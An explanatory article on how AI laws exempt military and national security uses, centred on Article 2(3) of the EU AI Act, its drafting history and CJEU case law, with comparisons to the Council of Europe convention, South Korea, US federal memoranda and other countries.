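# Exempting Military AI and Large Language Models from AI Regulation

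## What AI regulation covers and what an exemption does

AI regulation consists of binding rules that governments place on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. The broadest example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators elsewhere have instead issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

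An exemption places a use, actor or technology outside a law that would otherwise cover it. Most AI laws exempt military and national security uses. Several governments have also tried to exempt large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs are trained on very large amounts of text and can carry out many tasks from written instructions.

An exemption removes only the duties in the law that contains it. A military system outside the AI Act is still subject to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A company with no duties under the Act may still have many under data protection law. How much an exemption matters therefore depends on which duties it removes and from whom.

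### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes a system once it has further components, "such as for example a user interface". Developers can supply the model on its own as a download, as a physical copy or through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to it.

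A chatbot for job seekers can involve three organisations, and the law treats each differently. A developer trains an LLM and sells access to it. A software company licenses the model, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to a database of vacancies, adds a chat window and sells the result as a recruitment assistant. A hospital buys the assistant and puts it on its careers page.

The definitions are in Article 3 of the Act (European Commission online edition). The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own products. The software company is the provider of an AI system, specifically a "downstream provider", because it has integrated a model into a product. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A developer that sells its own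 chatbot is the provider of both the model and the system.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have no category of their own. The European Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, since it usually has some interface, so the rules for both apply.

These roles can shift after a sale. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published for comment its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which list three ways a deployer or reseller can take on a provider's duties. Either can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case would apply if the hospital bought an assistant meant only to answer questions about vacancies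 and used it to rank the applicants.

Much therefore depends on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition suits a product with one use, but an LLM product can have hundreds, and its provider may prefer to be vague about them. Under the draft guidelines, a system presented as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted it. The guidelines are not binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

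### Risk-based regulation

The Act ties the strictness of its rules to the harm a system could do. Recital 26 of the preamble calls this a "risk-based approach" and says the rules should fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four tiers of risk.

The Act's top tier covers banned practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and the use of AI to detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The second tier covers high-risk systems, which providers may sell if they meet a long list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. All other systems are minimal-risk and carry no duties under the Act. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that this last group would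 make up 85% of all systems.

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product covered by product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider who relies on it must document the reasons before the system goes on sale and must register the system.

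Two recruitment assistants built on the same model can therefore face different rules. One that ranks applicants is high-risk, while one that tells them where to send a form probably only has to be identified to them as a chatbot.

The provider of a high-risk system has these main duties:

- It must manage risk throughout the system's life. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, to test the system before release against measures fixed in advance, and to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
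- It must govern its data. Under Article 10 the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias and pay attention to where they came from.
- The system must keep logs. Article 12 calls for automatic records of events, so that people can trace afterwards what the system did.
- People must be able to oversee it. Article 14 requires a design that lets them understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and bring it to a safe halt.
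- It must be accurate and secure. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, according to Article 15, and protect it against errors and attacks such as the poisoning of training data.
- It must pass a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets all of these requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

For most listed uses, the provider carries out that last check itself. Under Article 43, an outside assessor, called a notified body, is involved in only one of the eight areas of Annex III, biometrics, and only in some cases. In the other seven, the provider follows an internal procedure. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Deployers have lighter duties. They must use the system according to its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu,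 *Article 26*), and employers must tell workers before using it on them (European Commission, text of the same article).

Critics think this leaves too much to the companies. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that many of the Act's key provisions hand regulatory tasks to providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". This affects how much protection the public loses through an exemption. Where the Act lets providers assess their own systems, an exemption removes their duties to assess risk in writing, keep logs and build in a way to stop the system, along with an authority's power to enforce those duties. It does not remove an outside inspection before release, because the Act never required one for those systems.

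Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

Those rules for models fit awkwardly with the four tiers, which sort systems by use, because the duties on a general-purpose model apply before anyone has settled on a use. Legislators added the category during the negotiations, and Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers it inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The European Commission defends it on the grounds that one model can form the basis of many products, and the companies that build those products need to understand the model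 to meet their own obligations. The recruitment example supports the Commission, because the software company must answer for the quality of its system's data but never saw the text on which the developer trained the LLM.

### Ways to fall outside a law

A law can exclude something on several grounds, and the AI Act uses most of them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints the Act's scope provision, Article 2, as amended in July 2026.

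Exemption by use depends on a system's purpose. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. A private contractor can therefore benefit, while a defence ministry is not exempt merely because it is a defence ministry. Systems and models that exist solely for scientific research are also exempt, and a person who uses AI in private life has none of a deployer's duties.

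Exemption by actor depends on who uses the system. The Act does not apply to foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU, if they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. A European police force using the same software would not qualify for this exemption.

A technology-based exemption depends on what a system is. The mildest form is a definition that leaves some systems out. The EU AI Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so the European Commission can say that not every automated decision-making system is within its scope. A stronger form would exempt a named technology that the definition covers. Several EU governments sought something close to this in 2023, when they proposed leaving foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose models)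 to codes of conduct.

A threshold uses a quantity to determine which rules apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk tied to the most capable models, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models below the threshold are exempt from the extra duties but still subject to the ordinary ones. A numerical threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, so the Commission has the power to adjust it.

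How a system is released can also affect whether the Act covers it. The Act does not cover systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. It also does not cover research and testing before release, except for trials in real-world conditions. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a developer builds into its own system does not count as placed on the market if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and it does not affect people's rights. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

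Finally, a law may have no rule for something. Minimal-risk systems face no obligations because their uses are missing from the lists, not because anyone exempted them by name. The practical result resembles an exemption but is easier to change, since the Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it under set conditions without a new act of parliament.

### Exempting a use and exempting a technology

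The military exemption depends on what a system is used for, while the exemption that governments have proposed for LLMs depends on the type of technology. The arguments for them differ, so someone can accept one exemption and reject the other. Supporters of the military exemption argue mainly about authority, saying that defence belongs to national governments, that armed forces need secrecy, and that other law already governs war. These arguments would apply equally to a language model and a missile guidance program, because they don't depend on how the software works. The arguments for the LLM exemption are about the technology and its industry. Supporters say that a model has no risk level until somebody applies it to a task, that early rules would burden developers who are still catching up, and that the law should regulate applications.

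The two kinds of exemption also fail in different ways. A use-based exemption depends on a declared purpose, which may change after the sale and which secrecy may prevent outsiders from checking. It works worst for products with both exempt and non-exempt uses. A technology-based exemption avoids these problems because it covers a language model no matter who uses it, but that also makes it too broad. It still applies when hospitals, banks and police use the model, and it leaves downstream companies with duties they cannot fully meet without the developer's help. Its definition must also keep up with the technology, which is hard when the same model can be a chatbot one month and part of an autonomous agent the next.

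Military AI and large language models are linked by dual use, which means that the same thing can serve both civilian and military purposes. Governments have long controlled exports of chemicals, machine tools and electronics on this basis. The military versions of many such goods differ from the civilian ones in some specification that an inspector can measure, but a general-purpose model may need no change. The same ability lets it summarise patient records and intelligence reports, and armed forces now buy the same general-purpose models that civilians use.

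If the software company sells its assistant to an army that uses that version only to sort field reports, the AI Act does not cover that version. The risk assessment, logs and human oversight that the Act might have required no longer apply. The developer still has duties for the underlying model because it also sells that model to civilians. An exemption for language models would remove those duties too. Regulating applications, as supporters of that exemption propose, would not restore any safeguards here because the army's application is already exempt.

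## How the EU AI Act exempts military and national security AI

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that are sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also provides that the Act does not apply in areas outside EU law and does not change national governments' powers over national security. The Act normally covers a foreign company whose system stays abroad if people in the EU use the system's output, but not if they use that output exclusively for one of the three exempt purposes. An American company that runs its own software at home and sends the results to a European army therefore has no duties under the Act for that work.

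Recital 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains how the main exemption clause should work. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals cannot override them.

### The wording of the main clause

The words "where and in so far" make the exemption partial. A system is outside the Act only to the extent that people sell, supply or use it for an exempt purpose, so software that is exempt when an army uses it can still fall under the Act when the police use it.

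The clause covers systems that are "placed on the market, put into service, or used". Providers do the first two, and deployers do the third. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, for money or free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use a system one has built oneself. A deployer can therefore be exempt when the provider of the same system is not.

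Because the exemption applies "with or without modification", an army can use an unmodified civilian product and still be exempt. In *Beyond the Scope*, a master's thesis on the exemption, Laag asks how much a developer can alter a system before it becomes an entirely new one. The answer doesn't affect the army, whose use is exempt either way, but it matters to the developer because a separate military version can be exempt in its own right, while a product sold to both civilians and soldiers cannot.

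The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. A provider that offers its system for even one other purpose has to comply with the Act. Recital 24 omits the word from its opening sentence, but the article prevails. The European Commission's online answers in *Scope and objectives* are also imprecise, because they describe the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose a system is offered or used for, not the one it was designed for. Translation software not designed for war is exempt when an army uses it to read intercepted messages, and a tool built for the battlefield loses the exemption when detectives use it.

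Because of the last phrase, "regardless of the type of entity", a private contractor can benefit from the exemption, and a public body is not exempt merely because it works in security. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding guide to the Act's bans, place Europol (the EU's police agency) and Frontex (its border agency) within the Act. This is probably because the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, and these agencies belong to the EU.

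An exempt system is outside the whole Act, including its bans. For example, the Act bans companies from selling systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. But the ban would not cover a company that sold such a system only to intelligence services for national security purposes. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, warned in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that banned systems could be "resuscitated" by governments for national security use.

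### How the clause grew

The exemption in the Commission's April 2021 proposal was much narrower. It covered AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The proposal's preamble limited the exemption further, to uses that fell solely under the Common Foreign and Security Policy, the framework through which EU governments act together abroad. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law found that the treaty chapter on that policy does not define "military purposes". It was therefore unclear whether the phrase covered soldiers using face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission.

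National governments began to widen the text that autumn in the Council, the EU body in which their ministers negotiate laws. Eighteen of them sent written comments, and on 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which held the chair, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It made three changes to the exemption:

- It added national security. This was the largest expansion in the whole negotiation, because it brought in domestic intelligence services, whose surveillance can reach any resident.
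- It deleted the link to the common foreign policy, so that the exemption plainly included what each country's armed forces do on their own account.
- It added a sentence to the preamble that brought a military system back under the Act if anyone used it for something else. This narrowed the exemption. Under "developed or used", a company could have argued that a system developed for an army stayed exempt whatever happened to it later.

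The Council unanimously adopted its full negotiating position on 6 December 2022. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the exclusion by then covered "national security, defence, and military purposes". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exclusion to the wishes of a number of member states. The Council's text introduced the phrases about modification and type of entity and dropped "exclusively", which made it the broadest of all the drafts. It also clarified that companies developing military systems without a government order would be exempt.

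The governments had tried similar wording before. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the wording to the Council's 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications that the EU never adopted. Vogiatzoglou describes that draft as the governments' response to a 2020 defeat in the EU's Court of Justice.

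The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's exemption, which covered only military purposes, so scope became one of the disputes in the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing for national ambassadors, negotiators failed to agree on scope in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October 2023. They put national security back on the agenda for 24 October, alongside the rules for foundation models, and planned another round for 6 December.

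In the final text, Parliament accepted the exemption for national security, and the Council accepted the return of "exclusively". That word matters most for companies that sell to both national security agencies and other customers. Under the Council's version, a firm that sold one product to police forces and intelligence services could have argued that its sales to the intelligence services were exempt. Under the final version, the firm must make the product comply with the Act. Article 2(3) has not changed since, although Parliament and the Council rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one in July 2026.

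### When a system changes use

Recital 24 justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security is the member states' own responsibility and that public international law is the better framework for military AI. The rest of the recital deals with systems that move between exempt and non-exempt uses.

If someone uses a military or national security system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The recital lists civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes as examples. Whoever uses the system this way must ensure that it complies, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that they must check this beforehand.

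A civilian agency that borrows an AI tool from an army can hardly comply with the Act unless the original supplier cooperates. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern how the provider built and tested the system. The agency did none of this work, and the documents it would need may be secret. As long as the supplier sells only to armed forces, it has no reason under the Act to cooperate.

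If a provider offers a system for both exempt and non-exempt purposes, the whole product must comply with the Act. Under the recital, military and intelligence bodies should still be able to use it for their own purposes, and that use stays outside the Act. Laag concludes that the design of a dual-use system has to meet the Act's requirements, but a security service's use of it does not. The service would receive a product that keeps logs and can be stopped, but the Act would not require anyone there to read the logs or supervise the output.

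In the last situation, the reverse of the loan, an army starts to use a product that its provider sold for civilian or police work. The army's use is exempt whether or not it adapts the product, but the provider must still meet its obligations for the civilian market. These rules all concern AI systems. Whether the exemption also covers the general-purpose models inside them is a separate question.

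### A test for deciding whether the Act applies

The clause and the recital together give a test in five steps:

1. Separate the people involved. Put the remaining questions once for the provider and once for each deployer, since the answers may differ.
2. Identify the purpose of what that person is doing with the system. Military, defence and national security purposes are exempt. Law enforcement, public security and humanitarian relief are not. It makes no difference whether the person works for a ministry or a company.
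3. Ask whether that purpose is the only one. A provider that also offers the system for a non-exempt purpose must make it comply.
4. Repeat the questions when the use changes, even for a day.
5. If the Act applies, find the system's risk tier to see which rules follow.

For example, a private manufacturer might write drone software that identifies vehicles in the camera feed and guides a weapon towards them, and sell it only to armed forces. Both the manufacturer and the armed forces are exempt, because the software is placed on the market and used exclusively for military purposes. If the manufacturer later offers the same software to mountain rescue teams for finding lost climbers, it becomes the provider of a dual-use system and must meet any requirements that apply to a rescue tool. The armed forces' use remains exempt.

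If an army and a police force share a camera system that recognises faces in live video, the Act exempts the army's use of it to protect a base against attack, but not the police's use. The Act calls this technology real-time remote biometric identification. The Commission's guidelines discuss nearly the same example and conclude that a company offering such a system for both law enforcement and national security must make it comply. The police may use live face recognition in public places only to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in specified serious crimes, and they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

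Soldiers who use the cameras while helping police patrol a railway station are probably subject to the same limits, because their purpose is public security. If soldiers and police watch one feed for both defence and public security, it is not used exclusively for defence, so the Act should apply under the wording of the clause. For now it would apply only in part, because the limits on live face recognition are in force but the requirements for high-risk biometric systems are not.

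If an army lends its image-analysis software to a civil protection agency for a week after a flood, the agency's use falls under the Act because Recital 24 covers temporary and humanitarian use. The agency is responsible for compliance, while the army's own use stays exempt. The agency's duties depend on the task. Mapping damaged roads would bring few or none because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Prioritising emergency calls is on the list, so once the high-risk rules apply, the agency would need evidence about the software's data, testing and accuracy, which it probably could not get in a week.

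The last case is surveillance software that a private firm runs for an intelligence service. The European Commission considers a private operator outside the Act when an intelligence service tasks it with using live face recognition to gather intelligence. If the firm also developed the software, its duties as a provider depend on its other customers. If it sells the same product to a police force, the product has to comply with the Act, but the work for the intelligence service stays exempt.

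Such products are not always used only by the customers their makers name. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cites Pegasus, phone-hacking software from the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally a national security product, but governments allegedly also used it for law enforcement, and abuses followed in many countries. The Act would apply to police use of a comparable AI system, but authorities could enforce it only if they learned of that use.

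### The doubt about private companies

The surveillance case also raises the main legal objection to the clause. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments have long argued that EU law therefore does not cover anything they do in its name. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice rejected that argument in two judgments. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let the government order telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies communications data in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep such data.

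The Court accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that the mere fact that a government has acted to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU law already regulated how telecoms companies handled their customers' data, and an order to keep or transfer the data interfered with that regulated activity. If the states had intercepted the communications themselves, without placing obligations on the companies, the EU's rules on confidential communications would not have applied.

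Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these rulings. The Court interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly, and Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to governmental activity that involves no private actor, but the AI Act exempts both public and private actors. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the Court's interpretation of the treaties should override the clause because it ranks above ordinary legislation. The same conflict came up during drafting, when the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked legislators to make any national security exemption subject to the rest of EU law.

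A contrary reading depends on who created the exemption. In the 2020 cases, a national government wanted to escape an EU law that covered the companies involved, whereas the EU's own legislators set the scope of the AI Act. The Court did not hold that the EU must regulate every activity within its powers, and a legislature that may choose not to pass an AI law can presumably pass a narrower one. The European Commission evidently sees no conflict. In its guidelines, it accepts that private operators can be exempt and, in the next paragraph, quotes the Court's statement that a national security measure does not free a state from EU law.

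The two sides also differ over what the judgments covered. In the 2020 cases, governments compelled companies to process data from their ordinary business. A contractor that an intelligence service hires to operate its software is closer to an extension of the state. The objection to Article 2(3) is therefore strongest where a government orders a telecoms company or an online platform to run an AI system on its customers' data, and weaker where the government hires a supplier.

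The contrary reading of the clause's validity seems better, but it does not allow a government to decide for itself what counts as national security. That is a question of EU law, which the Court interprets. Without striking anything down, the Court could limit the exemption considerably by reading "exclusively" and "national security" strictly. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission also wants the Act's exclusions interpreted narrowly.

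The 2020 rulings matter in any case because other EU law still applies to exempt systems. The EU's data protection laws have national security exceptions, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law limits these to processing by purely governmental authorities. If an intelligence service runs an exempt AI system on data that internet companies collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply. Laag expects the Court to require that such surveillance be necessary and proportionate. These rules protect people's data and give them remedies, but they do not replace the AI Act's requirements on testing, accuracy and human oversight.

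### National security and public security

The exemption covers national security but not public security, and the two are hard to separate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the Act's definition of law enforcement, which includes "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". An AI system that serves public security is therefore subject to the Act, even if it also serves national security.

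The Court first defined national security in *La Quadrature du Net*, as a state's interest in protecting its essential functions and its society's basic interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, or that directly threaten the population or the state, "such as terrorist activities". Later judgments held that neither road safety nor the administration of justice counts as national security.

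Public security has a similar definition. Vogiatzoglou points to a 2018 EU regulation on the movement of non-personal data, which says public security involves a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The regulation's examples include threats to the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population and military interests. Most of these would fit the definition of national security equally well.

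The Court distinguishes threats to national security from risks to public security by their nature, their seriousness and the specific situation behind them. Public security concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime. Verfassungsblog's article interprets the distinction as largely one of time, between a grave threat that is present or foreseeable and a risk that is always there, and expresses doubt that anyone can translate it into definite periods.

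Terrorism is the Court's example of a threat to national security, but the AI Act also regulates how police use AI against it. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the grounds on which police may use live face recognition in public. When an intelligence service and a police force use the same software to look for the same suspect, the service may be exempt while the police need authorisation. A government that wants to avoid the authorisation therefore has a reason to give the task to the intelligence service.

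A provider must know whether the Act applies when it puts a system on sale, but the Court's distinction depends on the threat when the system is used. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued in its paper on the draft that it is impossible to define a technology in advance as exclusively for national security, because a developer will not distinguish between software for investigating a drug gang and software for investigating a bomb threat. That goes too far, since a company can limit its sales to intelligence services by contract, although the contract cannot determine whether each later investigation is a matter of national security.

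Vogiatzoglou expects the market to partly limit the problem, because few companies can survive on sales to intelligence services alone, and those that also sell to police must either make one compliant product or maintain two versions. Vogiatzoglou therefore suspects that the exemption may be more of a "power play" than something governments will use often. This is plausible for ordinary products but less reassuring for systems that the Act bans, because a company cannot sell those to police, and intelligence services may be its only lawful customers in the EU.

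Until the Court rules on the clause, the Commission and national authorities are responsible for enforcement. A national authority would have to challenge its own government's national security claim, and countries may differ widely in how readily their authorities do so. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

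## Military exemptions in other laws and treaties

Most other instruments that regulate AI also exclude military or security uses, but few follow the EU in requiring only that a system serve an exempt purpose "exclusively". The Council of Europe lets each state choose whether to apply its rules to national security, and South Korean law leaves the government to list the exempt tasks by decree. Several countries have no military exemption because they have no general AI law, or none that imposes duties an army would need an exemption from.

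### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and commits states that ratify it to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 deals with defence and national security in separate clauses.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not cover "matters relating to national defence". The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for the EU to join, explains that this exclusion follows the Council of Europe's Statute. The 1949 Statute excludes defence from all of the organisation's work, so the negotiators had little choice.

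Article 3(2) provides that a state "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. A state that uses this exemption must still conduct those activities consistently with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions and processes. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains no such condition.

The condition adds little new law in Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights already binds intelligence services. It is mainly useful for stopping a government from arguing that the exemption frees it from those existing obligations. Governments do not have to apply the new treaty's requirements, such as independent oversight, to the exempt activities.

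Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That description fits the defence clause better, since the security clause is optional and conditional. But the security clause can cover activities "related to" national security even if they also serve other purposes. Opinio Juris also notes that the treaty's Explanatory Report extends the exemption to any type of entity. A private contractor can therefore benefit, as under the AI Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has warned about the AI Act's national security exemption, and the Center and the campaign Stop Killer Robots apply the same warning to this treaty.

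The treaty defines neither national security nor national defence, but it makes compliance with human rights law a condition of the exemption only for national security. If an army's intelligence branch uses an LLM to search intercepted messages, its government can avoid this condition by calling the work defence, although human rights law still binds it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea was the first jurisdiction outside the EU to enact a comprehensive AI law, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4(2) exempts AI "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes", in the translation by NYCU, a university in Taiwan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* has "developed and deployed exclusively" instead.

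The choice between "or" and "and" affects armed forces that buy civilian products. If either development or use for defence or security is enough, a version of a commercial language model that only the army uses could be exempt. If the law requires both, the exemption covers only systems originally built for those purposes. The EU's clause avoids this doubt because it clearly covers an army's use of civilian products.

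Unlike the EU's exemption, the Korean one also requires the AI to fall within a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, specified the exempt defence and security tasks in Article 2 and cited the EU's exclusion as a precedent. The ministry issued the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, according to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026). A published list gives companies more certainty than the EU's general terms, which providers must interpret themselves. The decree also lets the government widen the exemption without asking parliament to amend the Act.

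The exemption removes fewer duties than the EU's because the Act imposes fewer. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must have a risk management plan, be able to explain results as far as is technically possible, provide for human oversight and keep records. Operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computation must manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the ministry. The draft decree set the threshold for this second group at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. The Act bans no uses of AI, and Korean civil society groups criticised the lack of bans when the Act was still a bill (APC, 2025).

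Most of these duties would probably not have applied to weapons even without the exemption. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy, health care, transport and hiring among the high-impact areas, but not defence. The government can add areas by decree. For a chatbot that only the army uses, the main duty the exemption removes may be the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

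*Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* argues that the ministry's interpretation of the Act moves organisations that only deploy AI from the group the law regulates to the group it protects, leaving the duties with developers and distributors. Under that interpretation, an army that buys a finished system would have few duties even if the Act applied to it, so the exemption is even less important and mainly benefits the army's suppliers.

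### US rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's or South Korea's, but the White House regulates federal agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025, its Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide for human oversight. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a "component of a National Security System".

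US federal law defines "national security systems" mainly by function. They include information systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence work, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. Payroll and other routine business systems do not normally qualify, so an LLM that helps the Pentagon with salaries can fall under the civilian rules. But a system also qualifies if it is protected at all times by procedures for classified information, so an agency may be able to exempt a tool from the civilian rules by running it only on a classified network.

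On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued separate rules for the exempt systems. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) stated that the government "must develop safeguards for its use of AI tools" (White House, 2024), and a companion framework set out those safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy group EPIC, describes the framework's main parts: banned uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum risk management practices. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or remove human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

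The framework resembled the civilian rules in structure, but it was presidential policy, not an act of Congress, so a later president could withdraw it without a vote. Agencies' chief AI officers could also waive the minimum practices in some circumstances.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as having "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the new memorandum also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance". The 2024 framework is therefore no longer in force.

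Under the new memorandum, national security agencies' use of AI "must always be consistent with United States civil liberties" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to achieve this and contains no equivalent of the 2024 framework. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for national security systems, must issue policy on governing AI in those systems. Those policies could restore some of the lost safeguards, but the memorandum does not guarantee any particular one.

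Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the same memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as a turn towards caution. This is compatible with EPIC's reading, because Klare describes the government's stance towards AI companies, which had previously operated relatively freely, while EPIC is concerned with limits on the government itself. A government can supervise its suppliers more closely and still remove restrictions on how its own agencies use their products.

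### Countries whose laws have few duties or none to exempt

Japan relies mainly on guidance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classifies the country's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, as guidance rather than binding legislation. Japan also passed an AI promotion law in 2025, under which companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The law has no military exemption, but it also sets no penalties, so an exemption would give the armed forces almost no benefit.

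The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its nearest equivalent to an AI exemption is in the Data Protection Act 2018, which has a separate part for the intelligence services and exempts other organisations from many of its rules where national security or defence requires it. The Act covers only the processing of personal data, so a British military system that processes none doesn't need an exemption.

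A Brazilian bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would explicitly exempt AI systems developed and used solely for national defence. The phrase "developed and used" seems to require both, so a civilian model that the army adopts would still be covered by the law, as it would under the stricter reading of South Korea's law.

China has separate rules for particular kinds of AI rather than one general law. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so the military is outside the measures even though they contain no military exemption. The Data Security Law, by contrast, expressly leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

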